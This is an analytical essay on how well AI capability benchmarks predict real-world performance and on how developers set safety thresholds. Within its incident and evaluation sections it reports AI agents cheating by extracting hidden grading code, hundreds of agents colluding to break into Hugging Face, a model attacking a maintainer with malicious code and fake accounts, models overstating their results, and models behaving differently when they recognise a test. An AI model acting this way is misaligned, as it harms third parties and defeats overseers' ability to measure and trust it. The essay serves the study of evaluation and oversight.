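The best-known score for autonomous software work is METR's time horizon, which expresses a task's difficulty as the time a human expert needs for it. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form,

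P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the model's chance of success, t is the human time and b sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, the length of task at which the chance is 50%. Suppose h is eight hours and b is 1. The model then has an 80% chance on a two-hour task, 50% on an eight-hour task and 20% on a 32-hour task. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which in this example is two hours. Neither figure is the time the model spends working, since models usually finish several times faster than people.

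A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours may still succeed every time on some two-hour tasks and fail every time on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts would have helped it only with the last group.

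In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. It now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in METR's original analysis.

METR needed the new tasks because the old ones had become too easy to measure time horizons above 16 hours reliably. Cotra (2026) describes this problem from inside METR in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. METR then estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and by March Cotra thought the forecast was much too low. The 27-hour horizon METR measured in November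 is close to the forecast, though METR used different tasks.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more. If METR's human times were all off by the typical difference between two people's times, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. If that also held for the new tasks, a horizon of 27 hours could mean anything from 12 to 62. The error may well be larger for the new tasks, since Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, notes that most of their human times are estimates.

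The horizons have known biases in both directions. METR leaves out people who tried a task and failed, and including them raises the horizons by 28–47%. But METR thinks its times are too long for an expert who already knows the project, because its testers start with no background.

Task length in human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

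Cheating can also inflate a horizon. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating attempts. Counting them as successes overstates the model's ability to do the task, but they are evidence of skill at breaking into systems. A software score that excludes them doesn't capture that skill.

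### Code that passes the tests

METR's main tasks have clear success criteria that a computer can check, but much real software also has to satisfy people. SWE-bench, a popular benchmark, gives models real problems from open-source projects and runs automatic tests on their solutions. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that when human maintainers looked at AI-written changes that had passed, they rejected half for poor code quality or for breaking the project's conventions. At that rate, a model that passes 80% of the tasks produces acceptable code for about 40% of them.

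The rejection rate probably exaggerates how much of the work is useless. Maintainers also reject code written by humans, and a rejection is often a request for changes that the contributor then makes. The models tested are also at least eight months old. More importantly, an attacker doesn't need a maintainer's approval. Code for breaking into a server can be badly written as long as it runs. The gap between passing tests and satisfying reviewers is therefore good evidence that benchmarks overstate how useful models are to a software company, but weak evidence that they overstate danger.

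METR's randomised trial measured usefulness more directly. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to work on 246 tasks in projects they had contributed to for years, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

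The developers' knowledge of their own projects explains some of the contrast with the benchmarks. A model with a one-hour horizon can complete in one attempt a task that takes a newcomer an hour, but someone who has maintained the code for five years might need only ten minutes. A maintainer who uses the model also has to read what it wrote. The result applies to experts working in familiar code with tools from early 2025, and is weak evidence about beginners.

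METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, is harder to interpret. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less, but both intervals included no effect. By then some developers refused to work without AI, or held back the tasks they least wanted to do without it, so the trial probably missed the work on which AI helps most. METR thought the true benefit was likely to be larger. It's hard to see how a trial could avoid this problem when developers are reluctant to work without AI.

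### Work inside AI companies

AI developers have better data on real work, because their own staff use the models constantly. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI published in November. Agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

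In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks badly mislead. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, benchmark scores imply a time horizon 33 times the one observed inside OpenAI and 41 times the one observed inside Google. According to Faisal, the observed horizons are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

To get the ratio of 33, Naam converts a general index of benchmark scores into METR's units instead of using horizons that METR measured for the same models, which adds another source of error. The ratio also depends on using the 80% horizon. If OpenAI's agents complete 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, their 50% horizon is probably two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours, which is still a large gap but much smaller than a factor of 33.

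In the OpenAI figures, agents apparently fail a fifth of 16-minute tasks yet complete nearly half of those that take about three hours. This implies a small b in the formula for P, so failure depends surprisingly little on task length. Vague instructions or background that the employee forgot to mention could produce this pattern. So could impossible tasks, which METR screens out of its tests but employees often assign unknowingly. Part of the gap may therefore come from the tasks and instructions rather than the model.

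OpenAI describes its agents more favorably. In September, *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This doesn't contradict the November figures, because an agent can manage some long tasks and still fail at half of the shorter ones. But "can carry out" describes the agent's best work, and an employee who hands over a task needs to know how often the agent succeeds.

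### Research without an answer key

Models do worst on tasks that nobody can mark automatically. METR included a few of these in its November update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, although Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" and models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

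Two studies of AI research support the same conclusion. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) gave agents two questions that human researchers had studied without yet publishing their answers, so the agents couldn't look them up. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are a very small sample, and the researchers may have judged the results harshly because they had already answered the questions in their own way.

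In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI used a numerical target instead. It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the method, so the test no longer measured invention.

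Meanwhile, on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. The most likely reason for the difference is how developers train the models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the model's answers and reward correct ones. A check for whether a research direction is promising is much harder to write. Benchmarks need the same kind of check, so they mostly consist of the kind of work that models have practised.

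The best evidence against dismissing the high scores comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the main finding as being that Anthropic's models have been improving at about twice their earlier rate (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

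A doubling of progress and a 16-minute horizon could both be right. A researcher who runs 50 agents overnight and keeps the few good results may get a lot done with a tool that often fails, if the failures are easy to spot.

### Hacking tests and simulated networks

One reason to expect a different result in cybersecurity is that hackers' failures are usually easy to spot. The UK AI Security Institute sorts its hacking tasks by the experience a person would need. Models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks, which call for less than a year's experience, in early 2024 and about half by late 2025. In 2025 the institute tested the first model to complete a task that typically takes more than ten years' experience. Results have risen a lot since. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacking flawed software, so that benchmark can no longer measure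 further improvement.

Most such tasks are small and separate, whereas a real intrusion takes many steps, each depending on the last. The institute simulates this with cyber ranges, which are artificial networks of machines for a model to break through. The institute's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) describes a 32-step range modelled on a company and a seven-step range modelled on an industrial control system.

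With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the company network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, from August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The best single run used more tokens and reached step 22. On the industrial system, the newest models averaged less than 1.5 steps. In April 2026 the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, which completed every step on the company network in three of ten attempts.

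These networks had no live defenders, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. Real networks also contain thousands of machines and files that are irrelevant to the attacker's goal. Detection alone could greatly reduce a model's success rate. If each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting somebody who stops the attack, the chance of completing all of them unnoticed would be 0.95^32, or about 19%. A model that completes the simulated network 30% of the time would then complete the real one about 6% of the time. A careful attacker might keep the risk below 5% per step, but the tests didn't reward caution, so nobody had a reason to teach it to these models.

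Other omissions make the tests too hard. The model has to break into the one network it is given, whereas criminals can try many and exploit any they get into. If a method works against only 1% of companies, someone who tries 500 can expect to get into five. Many small companies also have nobody watching for alarms, so the simulated network is probably a fair guide to attacks on them, though not to an attack on a bank.

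### What happened outside the tests

In the most serious incident, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had been communicating through an unapproved message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. According to OpenAI, on July 19 five agents also built on others' work to run commands on the company's own research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

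So models can break into real companies' systems without anyone telling them to. The agents' targets were not simplified systems with a planted flaw, and hundreds of agents cooperated, whereas most benchmarks score one agent working alone. OpenAI evidently expected its isolation of the agents to hold, so it had underestimated what they could do together.

The same incident could also produce scores that are too high, because an agent that has read the grading code may pass an evaluation without having the skill being tested. A capability test can therefore understate how well a model hacks while overstating the other skills it scores.

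The break-in doesn't give a success rate. It became public because the attack succeeded, and it isn't known how many other systems the agents could have entered or how many similar evaluations ended with nothing worth investigating.

OpenAI later built a test based on the incident to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The test measures the models' behaviour rather than their hacking ability. Astra is presumably the better hacker of the two, given its perfect score on ExploitBench.

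Another incident occurred that month during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, according to the institute's report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). The model had internet access and was running without its cyber safeguards. The institute says no harm resulted.

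This attempt is weaker evidence of capability than the Hugging Face break-in. The model could operate on a real platform, and its plan included manipulating a person, which few hacking benchmarks involve. But because the attempt did no harm, it shows little about whether the attack would have worked against a less careful maintainer.

The institute's replays of the scenario are more useful for judging tests. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so the lower attack rate might not carry over to real use.

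In the third case, people used AI to defend software. On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, October 2026). Word leaked early, and organizations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days later, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but no mass attacks had been reported.

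PHP is a large, old and heavily examined program, and, unlike in Meta's 2024 tests, nobody could tell the auditors in advance that there were flaws to find. Their success suggests that high scores on hacking tests now correspond to a real skill. It is less clear how much of the work the models did, because human experts chose the target and presumably sorted real flaws from false alarms. Finding a flaw is also different from exploiting it, and the quiet week that followed may reflect fast repairs as much as any difficulty in mounting attacks.

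### Open-world evaluations

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) proposes deliberately collecting evidence similar to what incidents provide, since waiting for incidents is a bad way to learn what models can do. In an open-world evaluation, an agent attempts one long, messy task, usually in a real setting with live services and users. People may help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. Experts then read the records of what the agent did instead of relying on a single score.

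Kapoor and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmark scores can be too high or too low. They are too high because of contamination, because any task precise enough to mark automatically is also precise enough to train on, and because sealed test environments leave out the complications of real tasks. They are too low when an agent fails for an incidental reason, such as a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots), a limit on requests or a fiddly button. Cost also makes scores too low. Anthropic spent about $20,000 having agents build a C compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run), and hundreds of tasks at that price would be too expensive for any benchmark.

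In their first trial, they asked an agent to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Writing an app is a familiar benchmark task, but this agent also had to sign the app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and pass Apple's review. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it lost track of where some credentials were. The project cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on development. Nearly all the rest was spent on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review.

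The records showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers, which a pass mark would have hidden. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about the trial four weeks before publishing, and warn that app stores should prepare for agents submitting spam in bulk.

As Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, one success shows that something is possible, but not that it is dependable. They add that such trials can't rank models, because the same agent may vary more between runs than two agents differ. It can also be hard to tell how much the people who helped contributed to a success. Their survey of earlier trials found that human help often decided whether a run succeeded, and that agents remain much weaker at using a screen than at working with text.

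The method is also more limited for dangerous capabilities, because a researcher can publish a harmless app in a real store but can't attack a company without its consent. METR's reconstruction of the Hugging Face break-in is about as close as anyone has come to an open-world evaluation of hacking, and nobody planned it as one. Companies could volunteer their networks for a supervised attack, as many already do with human security testers, which would supply the live defenders that simulated networks lack.

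### Which way the tests erred

| Type of work | Result in tests | Result outside them | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software with automatic checks | high scores on SWE-bench | maintainers rejected half of the changes that passed | overstated usefulness |
| Everyday research tasks at OpenAI | up to 27 hours at 50% success | 46% of two- to four-hour tasks | overstated, perhaps tenfold |
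| Open-ended AI research | models often match or beat skilled people on coding and optimisation | both results rejected; at most 15% of the human gain | overstated |
| Finding flaws in real programs | ExploitBench solved completely | two critical flaws in PHP, with human auditors | roughly consistent |
| Breaking into real systems in large groups | most tests score agents singly | 700 agents attacked Hugging Face | understated |
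| Staying undetected on a defended network | not tested | no known measurement | no comparison |
| Copying itself to other computers | 60% success in simplified tests by 2025 | not seen to happen spontaneously by 2025 | no comparison |

In all the rows with overstated results, someone has to accept the work, such as a maintainer, an employer or another researcher. In hacking, an attack succeeds if it works on the target computer, and the attacker can discard every attempt that failed. That difference probably matters more than whether the work counts as software or security.

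The table makes the evidence for understatement look much stronger than it is. That evidence comes from one incident, while the evidence for overstatement comes from several studies and a large amount of everyday use. Ordinary users routinely produce evidence of failure, but successful attackers and the companies they attack have strong reasons to keep quiet.

The last two rows lack evidence for different reasons. There are many defended networks, and a willing company could provide the comparison within months. Self-replication is harder to test realistically, because a trial would mean letting a model try to spread across computers that its developer doesn't control, and after the summer of 2026 it would be difficult to promise that anyone could stop it. On the UK AI Security Institute's simplified tests, success rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, though the institute saw no sign that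 models were attempting self-replication unprompted.

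## Where the comparison with sensing holds, and what it means for safety decisions

Laboratory scores for Wi-Fi sensing are nearly always too high, but scores for dangerous capabilities have been too high for some kinds of work and too low for others. Similar faults inflate both kinds of score. Capability scores can also be too low because a test can easily miss much of what a language model can do, whereas a sensing model has little ability for a test to miss.

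### Faults in both kinds of test

Contamination inflates a language model's score much as leakage inflates a sensing model's, but it is harder to correct. Varga could regroup 420 recordings and retrain four small networks, but retraining a frontier model without the contaminated questions would cost far too much, so evaluators have to write new questions. But a contaminated score can still reflect real danger. If a model has memorised a working attack on a common program, an attacker can use that attack even if the model could never have devised it.

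Testing a language model with a single set of tools is like testing a sensing model in a single room. GPT-4 Turbo's score on Meta's hacking tests varied greatly with the set-up. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) notes that the same token limit can cause different errors, depending on the purpose of the test. A tight limit makes the measurement wrong if the evaluator wants to know the model's best performance. If the evaluator wants to know what the model can do within that limit, the measurement is right but may not apply to users with larger token budgets.

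Testing on too few tasks causes the same problem as testing on too few volunteers. Varga's held-out test had 140 samples, all from one person. An evaluator who runs a model ten times on each of 12 problems has 120 results but only 12 problems. If the model always solves half of them and never solves the others, the margin of error for its success rate on similar problems is about 28 percentage points either way. Treating the 120 results as independent would understate that margin as about nine points.

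Both kinds of score also need a baseline, which is chance for sensing and, for dangerous capabilities, what the same person could do without AI. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), most developers' safety frameworks instead compare a new model with existing AI models. Suppose a developer adds safeguards only when a new model raises attackers' success rate by at least ten percentage points over the previous model. Five models in a row could each raise it by eight points, for a total of 40, without the developer adding any safeguards.

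### Where the comparison breaks down

A sensing model usually gives one answer per recording, while a language model can retry and use tools. Users can adapt both, but adapting a sensing model mostly recovers accuracy it had in its original room, whereas better tools can raise a language model's performance far above its test score.

A fall detector has to work nearly every time, but a model that succeeds at a dangerous task even once can enable harm. CSIS describes research from August 2026 in which scientists used AI models to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of these, and 16 worked. A success rate of about 5% would make a fall detector useless, but here it counted as a breakthrough because the scientists could discard the failures. They also had specially trained models, DNA synthesis and a laboratory for screening the results.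 A low success rate is therefore much more worrying when a well-equipped team is using the model than when a novice is.

Attackers can also choose where to use a model, whereas someone who buys a fall detector has to use it in the home they have. Suppose a model can break into 40% of networks of one outdated type and none of nine other types. If the test covers all ten types equally, the model scores 4%. An attacker who knows about the weakness attacks only outdated networks and succeeds 40% of the time.

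*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore treats the worst behaviour found in a test as only a lower bound on how badly a system could behave. It cites a competition in which participants found over 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems, an effort few evaluation teams could match.

Finally, a room doesn't react to being part of an experiment, but a model may recognise a test and behave differently. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a framework for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic declines to guarantee that it will always meet its recommended standard for misaligned models, because models may become better able to "detect and manipulate testing". Testing in more rooms can make a sensing result more reliable, but if a model holds back whenever it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind will only repeat the error.

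### Adding up the errors

A simple equation shows how these errors combine:

measured score = deployed capability + inflation − shortfall from weak elicitation + noise

Deployed capability is the score that a particular kind of user would get in real conditions, with their own tools and budget. Inflation covers everything that makes the test easier than real use, such as leaked answers or a network with no defenders. The shortfall is what the user could get from the model but the evaluator did not. Noise is chance variation, which can raise or lower the score.

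Suppose a model scores 40% and noise is zero. Its deployed capability could be 25%, with 20 points of inflation and a shortfall of 5, or 70%, with 5 points of inflation and a shortfall of 35. The score overstates the model's ability in the first case and understates it in the second. More runs on more tasks would reduce noise but wouldn't reveal which case is true.

For most sensing models, the shortfall is small and the inflation outweighs it, so the direction of the error is predictable. For language models, either can be larger, so the error can go in either direction.

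Evaluators can estimate the terms by changing one thing at a time. For example, removing the unintended weakness from Meta's tests showed how much it had inflated GPT-4 Turbo's score. Raising the token budget until the score stops rising shows roughly how much of the shortfall came from the budget. But the terms can affect each other. A search tool may reduce the shortfall and also let the model find the answers online, so a higher score isn't always more accurate.

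AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's statement that it treats the result of any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". AI Lab Watch objects that these evaluations are meant to find an upper bound. That requires estimating the largest plausible shortfall between a model's test score and its deployed capability. If a model scores 40% and the shortfall is at most 15 points, its deployed capability is at most 55%, ignoring noise. Without a limit on the shortfall, a low score can't rule out any higher level of capability.

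*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that even an exact figure for deployed capability would not measure risk. CSIS compares a harmful outcome to a gate that can be reached only by ladder, with AI adding some of the rungs an attacker lacks. An error of a few points in a capability score matters most for attackers who are already close to being able to cause the harm.

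### From a score to a decision

Suppose 20% of models like the one being tested have a dangerous capability. The test catches 60% of the capable models and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Out of 100 models, 20 are capable and 80 are not:

| | Capable | Not capable | Total | Chance that a model in this row is capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass (the model shows the capability) | 12 | 8 | 20 | 60% |
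| Fail (it does not) | 8 | 72 | 80 | 10% |

A fail halves the chance that the model is capable, from 20% to 10%. Whether 10% is low enough depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. False reassurance leads a developer to release a capable model without safeguards. A false alarm leads it to add safeguards that the model didn't need. If p is the chance that the model is capable, and false reassurance costs L times as much as a false alarm, safeguards are worth adding when

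p × L > 1 − p

After a fail, this means L has to be more than 9. After a pass, it only has to be more than about 0.67.

| Cost of false reassurance compared with a false alarm | After a fail | After a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much | no safeguards | no safeguards |
| 5 times as much | no safeguards | safeguards |
| 20 times as much | safeguards | safeguards |

The test affects the decision only in the middle row. If false reassurance is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should add safeguards whatever the result, so this test is a waste of money. If it is 100 times as bad, a model's failure on the test would justify leaving out the safeguards only if the test caught more than 96% of capable models.

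The stakes can easily be that high. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a capable model without safeguards has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, the expected loss is $1 billion. Safeguards are then worth adding after a fail if a false alarm costs less than about $111 million.

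These calculations assume that the safeguards work perfectly. If the safeguards would prevent only half the harm, using them after a fail is justified only if false reassurance is about 18 times as bad as a false alarm, rather than nine times.

The 60% detection rate is also hard to measure in practice. A sensing researcher knows who walked past the antenna and can count the mistakes, but the only models an evaluator already knows to be dangerous are a few that researchers have trained to hide their abilities.

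False alarms can also lead to burdensome precautions. Astra, the OpenAI model with the perfect score on ExploitBench, illustrates the burden, although its alarm turned out to be justified. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI also acknowledged that restricting Astra's hacking abilities would prevent some legitimate work on fixing security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

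A false alarm also harms safety when it keeps a useful model from defenders. CSIS notes that AI systems in a US government competition found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 fixes. After the break-in, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. Giving trusted defenders access to a restricted model reduces the harm from false alarms, which makes it reasonable to restrict a model on weaker evidence.

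### What evaluators can borrow from sensing

The best sensing studies hold out whole people, rooms or sessions for testing instead of random recordings. Evaluators who tune prompts or fine-tune a model on practice tasks need a similar split. If the practice and test tasks come from the same software project, a higher score may reflect familiarity with that project. Holding out every task from some projects shows whether the improvement carries over to unfamiliar software.

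Sensing researchers also learn more when they report accuracy separately for a new room, a new person and a new device. In a capability evaluation, one combined score would likewise hide how much each change in conditions matters. Suppose a model breaks into 60% of simulated networks, 50% when thousands of irrelevant machines are added, 20% when there are live defenders, and 12% with both. A bank would care most about the 12%, while a small company with nobody watching its network should look at the 50%.

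The type of attacker matters just as much. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* finds that developers often don't specify whether a threshold refers to a novice or an expert, so they may underestimate the risk from experts. CSIS wants evaluators to state what human help is still needed, what physical obstacles remain, and whether the same ability helps defenders. Charnock and colleagues propose three standard levels of access for outside testers, from sending prompts to full access to the model's internal workings. If evaluators reported the level of access, readers could tell how much weight to give a low score.

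Publishing failures would help in both fields, but a failed attempt by a language model needs more explanation than a wrong label from a sensing model. The model may have refused, run out of tokens or lost its connection, or the task may have been too hard for it. Evaluators can often tell which by reading the log of the attempt. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* adds that a successful attempt can include dangerous steps that the score doesn't show.

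OpenAI had such a warning before the Hugging Face break-in. Weeks earlier, according to a timeline cited by CSIS, models in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat on tasks that were accidentally impossible. OpenAI patched the immediate flaws and resumed training, but within days the models had recreated their communication channel.

Full publication isn't always possible, because a detailed account of a successful attack could help someone repeat it. CSIS suggests disclosing enough about methods and limitations for auditors, but leaving out instructions for the attack. Commercial interests are a harder problem. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early audits of AI systems in which the developer chose and paid the assessor and could sometimes block negative findings. Such control would bias the published results much as selective publication does in sensing,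 except that the bias would be deliberate.

Researchers should also retest a model after adapting it, because adaptation can quickly make the earlier score out of date. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls for a new assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities that could undermine the case for its safety. That rule alone would miss gains from better tools, such as those GPT-4 Turbo made with Naptime. Google also monitors its models after release, which might reveal such gains.

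Anthropic instead publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of all its publicly available models. The company can catch improvements in tools this way, as long as it repeats the tests for each report.

### Can a safety margin make everything look dangerous?

Nobody can measure the shortfall exactly, so developers need a safety margin, and the European Union's code of practice requires one. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the margin must allow for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model and users who get around its safeguards, but developers often leave it out.

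Google's early-warning levels, called alert thresholds, provide such a margin. The company reasons that others may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than Google's evaluators do. It makes an exception for AI research, because it doesn't expect anyone to try harder than Google to speed it up.

Critics object that with a wide enough margin, every advanced model looks dangerous and the tests no longer distinguish between them. Anthropic's experience in biology supports the objection. When it revised its policy in February, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic added safeguards as a precaution, but found that its uncertainty made it harder to persuade others to act.

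Wide margins can also discourage honesty. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, crossing a threshold could require very costly safeguards or even a pause in development. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one. A wider margin makes crossings more frequent, which strengthens the temptation to explain them away. The February revision dropped the commitment to pause.

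But a margin can also make a test more useful. Suppose the developer in the earlier example lowers the score at which the test flags a model. The test now catches 95% of capable models but wrongly flags half of the others. For the same 100 models, the table compares both versions of the test with adding safeguards to every model. The last row assumes that the developer acts on the result and that false reassurance is 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

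| | Original test | Test with a margin | Safeguards for every model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable models missed | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| False alarms | 8 | 40 | 80 |
| Chance that a flagged model is capable | 60% | 32% | no test |
| Chance that a cleared model is capable | 10% | 2% | no test |
| Total cost, in false alarms | 168 | 60 | 80 |

The critics are right that a flag is weaker evidence of danger with a margin, since about two thirds of the flagged models are harmless. But the margin makes a model that the test clears much more likely to be safe, and 41 of the 100 models can go without safeguards. In this example, using the margin is the best choice when false reassurance is between about five and 40 times as bad as a false alarm. Above 40, the objection holds, and the developer might as well skip the test and put safeguards on every model.

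A precaution can also be temporary. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the company's highest cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls, and kept testing. By September 1, it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). With the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion before acting, the work would have continued under weaker controls for more than three weeks. One correct alarm doesn't show how often such alarms are correct, but OpenAI could have lifted the restrictions if later tests had indicated that Astra was below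 the threshold.

Google's framework allows for this by letting the company reset an alert threshold if further analysis shows that a model is still far from the critical level. The same rule would let a developer cancel an inconvenient alert, so it matters who checks the analysis. Ziosi and colleagues note that in American aviation the regulator, not the companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. AI developers mostly set their own thresholds. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report in only two cases. The first is when the report covers a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the public version omits important information. The second is when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for a review.
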